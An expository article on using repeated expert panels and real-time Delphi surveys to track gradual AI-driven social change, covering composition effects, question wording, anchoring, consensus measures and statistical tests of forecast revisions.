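# Long-running expert panels and real-time Delphi as a record of gradual AI-driven change

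## What a repeated expert panel measures

A repeated expert panel is a group of specialists who answer the same questions at intervals, over months or decades, so that researchers can follow how their judgment changes. Economists have long used such panels to track expectations of inflation and growth. Panels on artificial intelligence are much newer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced one that surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and experienced forecasters every month. The related Delphi method questions experts over several anonymous rounds. Its online variant, the real-time Delphi, drops the rounds and lets participants change their answers at any time. All these methods collect opinions, and they appeal most where direct measurement is weak, as it is for slow social change.

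### Change without a date

Many warnings about AI concern events to which a forecaster can assign a date and a probability, such as a cyberattack, an engineered pandemic or a sudden seizure of control by a machine. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a gradual loss of human influence. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well today partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so a government that neglects its citizens suffers for it. If AI does the work more cheaply, that dependence disappears and people lose much of their ability to steer. The paper gives the example of states that live on oil revenue, which rely less on taxes and respond less to their citizens. Losses in one system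 then spread to the others, for instance when firms that profit from automation spend the proceeds on shaping law and public opinion. "Many smaller shifts" would be enough to cause this, without a plot by any AI system or a single breakthrough.

The process could look like success for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues describe a stage of "relative disempowerment" in which output grows and public services improve while people's part in economic and political decisions shrinks. They propose tracking quantities such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, the proportion of popular culture created by humans, and the complexity of legislation as a proxy for whether humans can follow it. They concede that many of these societal systems have no outside reference point, and they leave open where the tipping points lie.

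A one-off forecast of an event reveals little about a gradual process like this. In a typical event question, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its AI panel whether AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62%. But humans could lose their influence over the economy without any such event, or keep it despite several. The same survey included a slower variable, the number of authoritarian states among the world's ten largest economies. The number is now two, and the median expert expected it to stay roughly the same through 2040. This variable is closer to the kind of change Kulveit and colleagues describe, but a country counts only once a democracy index classes it as authoritarian, so a long decline that stops just short of that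 threshold doesn't change the total.

The wording of an event question can also exclude a relevant event. The institute had asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order did not count because the models had already been released.

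Some accounts of gradual loss end in an event. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes lesser disruptions that weaken society's resilience until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. A forecaster could try to predict when that event will happen, but the years in which people could still act come before it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A panel does not need to settle in advance whether that assumption is correct. If progress stalls, experts who forecast AI's share of economic decisions every year can lower their estimates, and the record will include those revisions.

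### Panels, waves and revisions

A panel survey questions the same people repeatedly, and each round is called a wave. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares two waves. In the summer of 2025, the institute asked its panel how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. It asked again nine months later. The people who answered in both waves are the matched sample, in this case 264 experts and superforecasters (people selected for highly accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments). The change from a person's first answer to their second is called a revision.

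A repeated cross-section asks the same questions of new respondents each time. Two large surveys of AI researchers, in 2022 and 2023, did this, inviting people who had published in leading AI venues during the previous year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between the two surveys, to 2047. We can't tell from the two medians alone how many individuals changed their minds, or whether any did.

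How a question sets its date also matters. A fixed-event forecast concerns one stated date, as in the 2040 question, and that date gets closer with every wave. A fixed-horizon forecast always extends the same distance into the future. The institute's question about AI's overall impact on the United States "over the next 20 years" is of this kind. An answer from 2026 covers the years to 2046, and one from 2031 would cover the years to 2051. Fixed-event forecasts suit the study of how expectations change, as Yetman (2018) explains in *The perils of approximating fixed-horizon inflation forecasts with fixed-event forecasts*, because the outcome being forecast stays the same, so a different forecast must mean a different expectation.

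When a question uses a fixed horizon, such as "within 15 years", an expert's answer can change even if the expert's belief hasn't. Suppose an expert has always been certain that some milestone will arrive in 2045. The expert will answer no every year when asked whether it will arrive by 2040, but will switch from no in 2029 to yes in 2030 when asked whether it will arrive within 15 years.

Fixed-event questions have their own defect because their horizon shrinks over time. Suppose an expert gives the milestone a 5% chance of arriving in any year in which it has not yet arrived. At the start of 2026, this implies a 54% chance that it arrives by the end of 2040. At the start of 2030, if it still has not arrived, the chance is 43%. The expert's expectation about 2040 has really changed, but only because four years have passed without the milestone, and their view of the pace of AI is the same.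 In *From Fixed-Event to Fixed-Horizon Density Forecasts*, Ganics, Rossi and Sekhposyan describe a similar limitation in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running panel of economists whose probability forecasts mostly refer to calendar years.

Converting fixed-date forecasts into fixed-horizon ones also introduces error. The usual method estimates inflation over the coming 12 months by averaging forecasts for this calendar year and the next, weighted by how much of each year falls in the period. Yetman compared the results with true 12-month forecasts from the same economists and found an average gap of 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points, about a tenth of the inflation rate. A fixed date is therefore the better default for tracking slow change, provided that the analyst allows for the date getting closer.

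The classic Delphi also asks experts the same questions more than once, but its purpose is to produce a better group judgment than a meeting would. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed the method, and Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) applied it to prospects that included automated language translation, artificial organs and a manned landing on Mars. Dalkey's *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968) lists three basic features. First, participants answer anonymously, usually by questionnaire, which keeps a dominant speaker from swaying the group. Second, the exercise runs in rounds, and after each one the organisers report the group's opinions back to participants, usually as a statistical summary. Third, the result is a statistical score, such as a median, so participants don't have to agree on a compromise text. Khodyakov (2023)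 describes a modern online version in which participants answer questions in the first round, compare their answers with the group's and discuss them anonymously in the second, and answer the same questions again in the third. Delphi rounds belong to a single exercise and include feedback by design, while the waves of a panel are further apart because they are meant to record how judgment changes over time.

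### What moves the average

Most readers of a panel see only its average. When that average changes between two waves, the change has three components, and they add up exactly:

*change in the group average = revisions by those who stayed + composition effect + change in what the question measures*

A composition effect is a change in the average caused by a change in who answers, without anyone changing their mind. It can be large. Suppose 100 experts estimate the probability that AI systems will make most major corporate decisions by 2040, and 20 newcomers replace 20 of them before the second wave.

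| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 stayers | 25% | 25% |
| 20 leavers | 50% | – |
| 20 newcomers | – | 10% |
| Mean of all 100 | 30% | 22% |

The mean has fallen by 8 points, although none of the experts has changed their mind. A newspaper could wrongly report that they had become more doubtful.

A little algebra shows where the 8 points come from. Let *s₁* and *s₂* be the stayers' average answers in the two waves, *l* the leavers' average and *n* the newcomers'. Let *p* be the leavers' share of the first wave and *q* the newcomers' share of the second. If the question has kept its meaning, then

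*change in the average = (s₂ − s₁) + [q(n − s₂) − p(l − s₁)]*

The round bracket contains the revisions, which are zero here. The square bracket contains the composition effect, which is 0.2 × (10 − 25) − 0.2 × (50 − 25) = −3 − 5 = −8 points. The departures alone would have lowered the mean from 30% to 25%, and the newcomers lowered it by another three points.

Replacing a fifth of a panel can easily move its mean forecast, even if nothing about the newcomers is unusual, because equally qualified experts can differ widely. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the total variation in their panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

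Averages outside panels can also change because the group changes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert estimated that American chatbot users would on average want about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026. Some forecasters expected new users to pull that average down as AI spreads, which could happen even if every existing user valued AI as much as before.

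To separate stayers from newcomers, the organisers must track each participant's identity across rounds, which even well-established panels have not always done. Yetman starts his analysis of the Survey of Professional Forecasters in 1990 partly because, under the survey's earlier management, one identification number could stand for different forecasters. An apparent revision in those years may therefore be a difference between two people's forecasts. Some participants also seem to disappear for long stretches and then return, and the paper files that could explain this no longer exist.

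Revisions can also cancel out, so their average can be close to zero even when answers move a good deal in both directions. When the institute repeated its 2040 question, 15% of participants had moved up by more than one level and 11% had moved down by more than one.

The change in what the question measures is the hardest component to estimate. It is the difference between the second-wave panel's answers and the answers the same people would have given if the question had kept its first-wave meaning. Nobody observes those hypothetical answers. When organisers have reworded a question, they can give half the panel the old version and compare the results. They can't do this when the wording is the same but experts now understand "AI system" differently, so the shift in meaning looks like a revision.

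Wording can change AI forecasts considerably. Sarma and colleagues give 2116 as the 2023 survey's median date for the full automation of labour, 69 years after the median for machines that outperform humans at every task, although the two ideas sound similar. Different framings of the same definition can move estimates by 10 to 15 years. Much of this effect cancels out when two waves use the same framing, but a change in framing between waves directly affects the measured difference, by an amount that can be about as large as the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

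### Reading a genuine revision

If the same experts give different answers to a question whose meaning has stayed the same, their views have changed, but the cause is uncertain. The world may have changed, the experts may have learned something that was already true, or their mood or social environment may have shifted.

The simplest reason for experts to revise a forecast is that the world has changed. For example, a legislature allows AI systems to own assets, and experts raise their forecasts of AI's share in the economy. If most revisions were like this, a panel's record would follow structural change fairly closely.

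Revisions that come from learning are harder to date, because forecasters may learn of a change well after it happens. On May 8, 2026, while the institute's survey was still open, METR, which measures the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete, added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results. The model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert 3 hours and 6 minutes, while the best figure when the survey opened in April had been 1.5 hours. A forecaster who raised an estimate the next day was responding to the published score, but the model could already do those tasks before METR released it. That delay was short. With gradual disempowerment it could be years, since prosperity might hide the loss of power, and a decline that began in 2027 could appear in the record as a revision in 2032.

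Experts can also learn a good deal while hardly revising their forecasts. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by a team that models AI progress, reports that the team's evidence and methods had noticeably improved and its confidence had grown, but its forecast dates became only slightly earlier. A panel that collects only single best guesses would record the small shift in dates and miss the increase in confidence.

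The remaining changes come from mood and milieu, such as a new employer, more anxious colleagues, or a run of alarming headlines. The Delphi experiments suggest that such influence is possible. Dalkey found that in most cases a wide spread of opinion in the first round narrowed steadily in later ones, even though the feedback between rounds was usually just a summary of participants' answers. Participants may have converged partly because they learned from other people's estimates, which are a kind of evidence, and partly because they felt pressure to conform. Panel members who read their own panel's published results are open to the same pressure.

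Sarma and colleagues note that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for human-level AI, and they take this consistency to strengthen the signal. The agreement is evidence against the idea that the survey shift comes only from a change in who responds, because a change of respondents in one survey would not move a market. It is weaker evidence against a shared mood, since survey respondents, traders and modellers read much of the same news and often each other's forecasts.

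The experts' own explanations can narrow down why their answers changed. If an expert cites a new law, others can check that reason against the law's date, which they can't do if the expert writes only that progress feels faster.

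## How a real-time Delphi works

A real-time Delphi collects explanations of this kind with the answers and shows both to the group while the exercise is still running. Theodore Gordon, who had co-written RAND's 1964 forecasting study, and Adam Pease, who ran a small software company, introduced the method in *RT Delphi* (Gordon and Pease, 2006). They illustrated it with the question of which strategies would best deal with terrorist acts that a single deranged individual might start.

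### From rounds to a running questionnaire

*The Delphi Method*, a handbook chapter by Gordon (2016), describes the procedure. Suppose a panel is forecasting the year by which AI systems will make most major corporate decisions. A participant logs in to a website, enters a year and types a reason for it. The site immediately recalculates and displays the group's average or median. The participant can also read everyone else's reasons. If the answer is far from the group's, typically outside the interquartile range (the middle half of all answers), the software flags it and requests further reasons. The participant can then change the answer, argue against the others or leave the answer unchanged. Participants who return "in a minute or a day" see their earlier answers, along with any change in the median and any new arguments. They can revise their answers as often as they like until the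 organiser closes the questionnaire, and the answers at that point are the group's result.

Platforms differ in when participants first see the group's figures. In IZT's *Real-Time Delphi*, a method description from a German research institute, everyone reads the others' assessments from the beginning. *Modifying the Delphi method with continuous real-time data analysis* (Steiner, 2026) describes Durvey, a platform Steiner helped to develop, on which experts can see the results immediately after submitting their own answers. The order matters for studying change because organisers can record an answer as an independent judgment only if the expert gave it before seeing the group's median. Otherwise, they can't tell how much the group influenced it.

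Gordon and Pease wanted above all to save time. Gordon says each round of a classic Delphi takes weeks, whether the forms travel by post, fax or e-mail. In 2004 the US defence research agency DARPA, which wanted quicker expert judgments in tactical situations, funded Pease's company to work on the problem. Gnatzy, Warth and colleagues (2011), in *Validating an innovative real-time Delphi approach*, add that the classic format gives the facilitator complicated tasks and makes progress hard to track over time. An early use of the real-time method was a worldwide study for a set of energy scenarios, run for the Millennium Project, an international futures-research organisation. Gordon (2007), in *Energy forecasts using a “Roundless” approach to running a Delphi study*, judged the information as rich as the slower method would have produced, though he was assessing his own invention.

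A drawback of this speed is that the group usually reads comments as participants typed them, without any editing. RAND's researchers used to rewrite the reasons for extreme opinions so that each had equal weight and a gifted writer had no advantage. Cuhls (2023), in *Argumentative Delphi Surveys*, warns that single opinions can become dominant when comments are unedited, which the Delphi method was meant to prevent.

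The software allows an organiser to keep the questionnaire open for years rather than a few weeks, and in principle it would then record every change of mind on the day it happened. But the figure on the screen would mix fresh answers with stale ones. Suppose 100 experts all put the chance of some development at 20%. A year later all of them privately think it is 40%, but only 30 have logged in to say so. The median is still 20% and the mean has risen only to 26%, so a reader would wrongly conclude that most experts hadn't changed their minds. An open questionnaire is therefore useful for tracking change only if the organisers date every answer and also record when an expert has looked at an old answer and decided to keep it.

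The alternative is to close the exercise and repeat it at intervals, as Japan has done every five years with its national Delphi. Everyone then answers at about the same time, which solves the problem of stale answers, and the real-time format makes each repeat cheaper.

### Comparisons with the round-based Delphi

The best evidence on replacing rounds with a real-time format comes from medicine. Quirke, Battin and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Round versus Real-Time Delphi survey approach for achieving consensus*, randomly assigned 222 people (parents and caregivers, healthcare providers, and researchers) to a three-round or a real-time Delphi. On a nine-point scale, they rated 92 outcomes that future trials of treatments for newborns with a brain disorder might measure, such as seizures or cerebral palsy. After someone in the real-time group rated an outcome, the page refreshed to show how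 each type of participant had rated it, and they could change their rating or move on.

| | Three rounds | Real time |
|---|---|---|
| Participants assigned | 111 | 111 |
| Participants who completed the survey | 60 (54%) | 92 (83%) |
| Weeks open, including recruitment | 20 | 14 |
| Outcomes with consensus for inclusion | 50 | 65 |
| Standard deviation of ratings, first to final | 2.17 to 2.08 | 1.92 to 1.87 |

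Completion rates in the two groups differed only after the first round. In the three-round group, 94 people finished round one, 72 finished round two and 60 finished round three. Those 94 people were 85% of their group, about the same share as completed the whole real-time survey. The real-time format therefore raised completion by letting people see the feedback and reconsider in the same sitting, before they lost interest, rather than by making them keener to take part.

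Quirke and colleagues report that every real-time participant returned at least once and the most active returned 29 times, but most ratings never changed.

The two surveys produced the same verdict on 67 of the 92 outcomes. For the other 25, one group reached consensus for or against inclusion while the other reached no consensus. The real-time group was more favourable in 23 of these 25 cases. The format may have caused this, or dropout may have, since the three-round group had lost nearly half its members by the end and the real-time group had not. Chance also affects verdicts that depend on a threshold. An outcome needed a high rating from about 70% of participants, and with 60 respondents, random variation typically shifts that share by about six points in either direction.

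Quirke and colleagues conclude that the real-time survey achieved better convergence, but their figures only weakly support this. Over all ratings, the standard deviation, a measure of spread, fell by 0.09 points in the three-round group and 0.05 in the real-time group, both tiny changes on a nine-point scale. They base their conclusion on the minority of real-time ratings that participants changed. Those changes had a standard deviation of 2.15 points, against 0.82 in the three-round group, and they infer that real-time participants rarely changed a rating but moved it further when they did. But 0.82 is also their figure for all ratings in the three-round group, so they seem to have compared only the changed ratings in one group with both changed and unchanged ratings in the other. That would produce a large gap even if participants in both groups behaved identically.

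Earlier comparisons are harder to interpret. Gnatzy and colleagues found no significant difference between the two formats, but Quirke and colleagues point out that the surveys Gnatzy's team compared used different data, at different times and places, with different participants. *Using the Delphi method to engage stakeholders* (Geist, 2010) also compared two studies in different formats, one of which used paper questionnaires. The choice of platform is another source of variation. *Real-Time Delphi in practice* (Aengenheyster, Cuhls and colleagues, 2017) compared the existing software tools. According to Cuhls, very few tools let participants exchange arguments that update as the survey runs, so organisers often have to commission their own.

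On this evidence, the real-time format is quicker and fewer people drop out. It is less certain whether the results are the same.

### The influence of early answers

Experts in a real-time Delphi respond to slightly different figures depending on when they arrive, as Steiner notes, whereas everyone in a round-based Delphi sees the same summary. The first participants see little or no feedback, and their answers become the feedback for those who come next.

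A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose experts answer one after another, and each reports a blend of their own private estimate and the mean on the screen, with weight *w* on the screen. Expert number *k* then moves the mean by only (1 − *w*)/*k* of the distance between it and their private estimate. After *n* experts, the share of the final mean that comes from the first one is

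*share of the first answer = (1 − (1 − w)/2) × (1 − (1 − w)/3) × … × (1 − (1 − w)/n)*

If everyone ignores the screen, *w* is zero and the first expert's share is 1/*n*, or 1% in a group of 100. If everyone gives the screen and their own view equal weight, that share rises to about 11%.

Organisers can reduce this by having a starter group answer blind. Quirke and colleagues first recruited 17 people, from all three types of participant, and showed them no results until the survey had opened to others. *Development of a Core Outcome Set for research studies with older adults* (2026), a plan for a similar survey in emergency medicine, calls for at least five starters from each of three groups. Durvey can hide the results until a set number of experts have answered. In the model, 17 blind starters cut the influence of any single person to about 2.4%. But together the starters still determine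 41% of the final mean, although they make up only 17% of the participants, so the organisers' choice of whom to invite first matters a good deal. If a survey on AI and employment opens with 17 people from AI companies, the economists who arrive in the second week will be reacting to the views of those 17.

Real participants pay less attention to the screen than the model assumes, at least when they have to answer before they see it. In the trial, the first 17 people to join left 93% of their ratings unchanged, and those who joined later left 86% unchanged. Among those who did change a rating, the first recruit closed an estimated 78% of the gap to the group's final mean, while the last recruit closed all of it. This difference is partly arithmetic, because a latecomer sees a mean that is almost final, whereas an early participant adjusts towards one that others will later shift.

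These figures show how people adjusted, but not whether different first participants would have led the group to a different result. To find out, organisers would have to run several copies of the exercise in parallel, each with its own first participants, and compare the results.

Theory gives some reason to expect differences. Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy (2024), in *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, built a computer model of a group that discusses how to rank a set of options. Early speakers influenced the outcome more than late ones, and this could happen even when every member was fully rational, so better experts would not necessarily remove the problem. A group can also be swayed without a persuasive speaker. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports substantial social influence in a laboratory experiment on questions with objectively correct answers, even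 though participants saw only a summary of the others' answers between attempts.

Arguments added early can also gain an advantage. Cuhls describes a variant, the Dynamic Argumentative Delphi, that researchers tested on a large scale in a foresight project for the European Commission. The organisers attach two or three opening arguments to each statement about the future. Every participant must then support a numerical estimate by choosing an existing argument or adding a new one, and the software ranks the arguments by votes. This allows hundreds of people to take part without anyone editing their comments. But an argument added on the first day has more time to collect votes than one added on the last, and a high ranking will bring it more readers.

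Letting participants return and revise their answers is meant to correct for all this. Cuhls considers it essential, and objects to surveys that call themselves a Delphi but show people the earlier answers without letting them revise their own. This works only if early participants return, so organisers need to send reminders and report how many people acted on them.

### Consensus and stability

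Delphi organisers usually want to know whether the group agrees and whether its answers have settled. A group can reach agreement without stability, or stability without agreement, though people often treat the two as the same thing.

OTexts' *The Delphi method*, part of a forecasting textbook, defines consensus as a fall in the variability of the answers to a satisfactory level, and the organisers decide what is satisfactory. For dates and probabilities, the usual measure is the interquartile range. For ratings, it is often the share of people who choose certain points on the scale. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used one of the stricter rules in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a large Delphi in which experts rated on five-point scales who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. They declared consensus only if at least 90% of the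 answers lay within one point of the median and more than 60% lay exactly on it. If 55% of a panel chose 4 and 45% chose 5, every answer would be within one point of the median, but the panel would fall short of consensus because too few people chose the median itself. Under a looser rule, the same answers would count as strong agreement, so a report that "experts reached consensus" means little unless it includes the definition.

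Dropout can also produce consensus. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (2025) reviewed 287 studies and found that an average of about 60 experts took part in the first round and 47 in the last. Panels that did not grow shrank by an average of 19%. If the people who leave are mainly those who disagree with the majority, their departure alone is enough to narrow the spread of answers.

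Stability means that answers have stopped changing, and organisers can measure it for the group or for individuals. For the group, they compare the median, the spread or the whole distribution of answers from one round to the next. For individuals, they count how many people gave the same answer in both rounds, or compute a coefficient such as kappa, which corrects for matches expected by chance.

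An example with ten experts shows why these measures can disagree. Suppose five experts give a development a 10% chance, five give it 70%, and everyone repeats their answer in the next round. The answers are stable, but there is no consensus. If the two camps instead swap answers, the distribution stays the same, so the group measure shows complete stability even though every expert's estimate has changed by 60 percentage points.

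Many studies stop once the group's results stop changing. *Toward an Occupational Justice–Informed Vocational Rehabilitation Framework for Mental Health Service Users* (2026), for example, ended after two rounds because the results barely differed, and treated this as a sign of stable opinion. However, only eight of its 11 participants stayed for the second round, and the paper acknowledges that the dropout could have affected the consensus.

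Stability is harder to establish without rounds. The organisers of a real-time Delphi have to choose which dates to compare, and the answers will look stable if nobody logs in between those dates. The organisers need the login records to tell whether panellists have settled on a view or stopped taking part.

For slow social change, a stable disagreement can be more informative than a consensus. Saeri and colleagues found that after three rounds their experts still disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were, above all for risks without historical precedents, such as the centralisation of power or AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. They say a Delphi exposes these disagreements but does not resolve them. If a panel remained divided for a decade and one camp then changed its view, that would be worth investigating. An organiser who had pressed for consensus in the first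 year would have no record of the two camps.

### Convergence now and change over years

Over the six weeks of a single exercise, AI's share of economic decisions will barely change, but the median shown on the screen may change every day. If the experts' estimates converge in that time, as they did in Dalkey's experiments, the most likely reason is that the experts have read each other's estimates and arguments, so the convergence isn't a sign that the future has become clearer. The exception is when major news breaks while the questionnaire is open, and dated answers would show whether the revisions followed it.

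Between two exercises that are years apart, the world has had time to change, so a shift in the answers may be evidence about the world. But each exercise also has its own internal history. Let *a₁* and *a₂* be the average answers before any feedback in the two exercises, and let *g₁* and *g₂* be the amounts by which the group's interaction then moves them. The final results are *a₁ + g₁* and *a₂ + g₂*, and so

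*change in the final result = (a₂ − a₁) + (g₂ − g₁)*

Suppose experts in 2026 put the likelihood of some development at 30% before they see any feedback and at 36% afterward. In 2031 they start at 38% and end at 37%. The final results rose by only one point over five years, although the independent answers rose by eight, so comparing only the final results would miss almost all of the change. Interaction could also produce a trend in the final results when the independent answers hadn't changed.

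The medical trial gives a rough idea of how large such accidents can be. Its two groups came from the same pool of people at about the same time, yet they reached different verdicts on 27% of the outcomes. If someone had run the real-time survey five years after the three-round one, they might well have reported those differences as changes in opinion. Researchers running a series of exercises should therefore keep the same format, store the answers people give before feedback, and treat those as the main record of change. Even these answers are not wholly independent if the same experts return, since they may remember the previous discussion.

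No real-time Delphi on AI appears to have followed the same people for years yet. Sarma and colleagues cite a review that found 13 Delphi studies on AI futures between 2014 and 2024. They also mention a new design, Real-Time AI Delphi, in which generative AI models help the group reach consensus, partly because traditional studies take a long time and many participants drop out. *Forecasting the future of smart hospitals* (2024) used the real-time format for 23 statements about healthcare technology because its organisers feared that busy participants would abandon a study with rounds.

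The study by Saeri and colleagues is the closest to a baseline, although it used rounds. They questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in September, October and November 2025, and 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. That is well above the 54% in the three-round arm of the medical trial, so a Delphi with rounds doesn't have to lose half its members. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, and each risk received between 34 and 163 sets of ratings. Some of these risks are gradual, including the centralisation of power, and inequality and unemployment. For each of these two, the panel put the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 above 10%, even if governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions.

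Saeri and colleagues recommend questioning experts repeatedly to track how their judgment develops as AI advances. Their published data would make a repeat easier, but its organisers would first have to reconsider the severity scale. The top level begins at a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy, and Saeri and colleagues suspect that experts can picture such thresholds more easily for attacks than for gradual social and economic shifts. An expert who watched human influence decline slowly from 2025 to 2030 might not know which level to choose, so the ratings could miss the change that the repeat was meant to detect.

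## Statistical tests of whether forecast revisions carry information

A panel that keeps its questions and format steady will have a record of dated forecast revisions after a few waves. Revisions that respond sensibly to news show a different statistical pattern from those that underreact, overreact or are partly random. Economists and psychologists have developed tests based on these differences. Some use only the forecasts, while others also require the outcome, which for a question about 2040 will not be known for years.

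### Why good revisions are unpredictable

Suppose a forecaster has to state the probability that a fair coin will land heads on both of two tosses. The right answer is 25%. After the first toss, it becomes 50% if the coin landed heads and 0% if it landed tails. The forecaster knows in advance that the answer will change, but the two possible new answers average 25%, so the best guess of the next answer is the present one.

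The same holds for any rational forecast. An expert who expects next year's news to raise an estimate from 20% to 30% already has a reason to say 30% today. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. If *p₁* is the probability now and *p₂* the probability at the next wave, then

*expected value of p₂, given everything the forecaster knows now = p₁*

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, built a test on this idea that needs only a series of forecasts of the same event. If each forecast contains all the information available at the time, nobody can predict a revision from the revisions before it. In its simplest form, the analyst estimates *b* in

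*next revision = b × last revision + surprise*

For a rational forecaster, *b*, the slope from regressing each revision on the previous one, is zero. If *b* is 0.5, an upward revision of 4 points is followed on average by another of 2 points, then 1 point, and so on, toward a total of 8. The forecaster should have moved all 8 points at once. Nordhaus examined forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found a positive correlation between revisions in 50 of 51 tests.

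If experts are slow to adjust their forecasts to new information, a steady rise in a panel's forecasts over five annual waves could reflect either five years of change in the world or one event in the first year that the experts took five years to absorb.

Random noise in experts' answers makes successive revisions negatively correlated. If an expert happens to answer too high in the second wave, the third answer will probably be lower, so an upward revision tends to be followed by a downward one. When answers are pure noise around a fixed belief, the correlation is −0.5. Sluggish updating pushes the correlation up and can cancel out the effect of noise, so a correlation near zero doesn't prove that the experts are rational.

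The test also needs a lot of data. Nordhaus and Durlauf's *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* used about 1,200 revisions from four major forecasters and their consensus. A young panel has only a few waves for each question, but Clements's *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (1997) showed that pooling forecasts of different events can increase statistical power.

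### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, derived a different test from the martingale property. A rational forecaster who keeps changing their mind should, on average, be getting closer to certainty. Augenblick and Rabin define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability. They define uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. Between any two dates,

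*expected movement = expected fall in uncertainty*

In the coin example, the first toss moves the forecast by 25 points whichever way it lands, so movement is 0.25² = 0.0625. Uncertainty starts at 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. It rises to 0.25 after heads and falls to zero after tails, an average of 0.125, so the expected fall is also 0.0625.

The general proof takes one line of algebra. For a single revision from *p₁* to *p₂*,

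*movement − fall in uncertainty = (2p₁ − 1)(p₁ − p₂)*

The forecaster knows *p₁*, and the expected value of *p₁ − p₂* is zero, so the right-hand side averages zero whatever the news. If movement is consistently too large, the forecasts tend to move back towards 50%, as they would if experts overreacted to news or forgot older evidence. If it is consistently too small, the experts may be underrating new evidence or giving too much weight to their earlier beliefs.

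Suppose a panel asks an expert every year for the probability that AI systems will make most major corporate decisions by 2040, and the expert answers 20%, 30%, 25% and 35%.

- Movement is 0.10² + 0.05² + 0.10² = 0.0225.
- Uncertainty goes from 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16 to 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275, a rise of 0.0675.

The expert has changed their mind three times and is less certain than at the start. Movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty by 0.0225 + 0.0675 = 0.09, but this alone doesn't show that the expert made a mistake. A forecaster who has just seen the first coin land heads has made no mistake, yet their movement is 0.0625 and their uncertainty has risen by 0.0625. The equality holds on average across all the paths the news might have produced, and the analyst has seen only one of them.

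A single path is suspicious only if its total movement is very large. Augenblick and Rabin's 2019 manuscript, *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, gives a formula for the limit. For a forecast that starts at 20%, a rational forecaster has less than a 5% chance of producing total movement above about 2.2. The expert in the example would need almost 220 ten-point changes to reach that, or 18 years of monthly answers. Very small movement on one path is never conclusive, because a rational forecaster can approach certainty in tiny steps.

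Analysts therefore have to pool many paths. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin advise against using the test unless the total movement in the data is at least 3. It would take 134 paths like the one above to reach that total. In the manuscript's simulations, when forecasters moderately underreacted to news, the test detected the underreaction in 13% of samples of 10 paths, 25% of samples of 30 and 63% of samples of 100. Each simulated path contained up to 100 pieces of news, far more than a panel has waves. A standard test for correlation between successive revisions detected the underreaction in only 14% of samples, even with 100 paths. That test should do better on other mistakes, such as an overreaction that the forecaster corrects at the next opportunity.

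Augenblick and Rabin also ran their test on a forecasting tournament in which 3,408 people gave almost 600,000 probabilities for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their probabilities moved 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified. This excess movement depended partly on the forecaster. Among people who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with that in the second half.

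Random error in the answers could also produce this result, since it adds movement without reducing uncertainty. To explain the whole 20%, the error would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points when the true belief was 50%, which Augenblick and Rabin consider implausibly high. That judgment is reasonable for volunteers who followed the news and updated their own forecasts, but less safe for experts who answer dozens of questions once a year and may not remember their last answers. Rounding matters less. In one simulation, rounding every answer to the nearest 10% raised measured movement by about 9%, and rounding to the nearest 5% hardly changed it.

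For forecasts of quantities, such as AI's share of GDP, the organisers need to collect a range as well as a best guess. A rational expert's best guess can move a lot if the range of possible outcomes is wide enough, because expected movement equals the expected fall in the variance of the expert's forecast.

### Errors and revisions in economic panels

When outcomes are known quickly, analysts can check directly whether forecasters revised their forecasts enough. Much of this work uses the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly panel with forecasts going back to 1968, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia now runs. About 40 anonymous forecasters contribute at a time, each with an identification number that lets researchers follow their answers. The median member contributes for about 16 quarters. Towards the end of the second month of each quarter, they forecast variables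 such as GDP, inflation and unemployment for the current quarter and the next four. Successive surveys therefore cover many of the same quarters, giving researchers a long series of revisions. The survey also collects long-run productivity forecasts, but the tests described here use forecasts whose outcomes are known within about a year.

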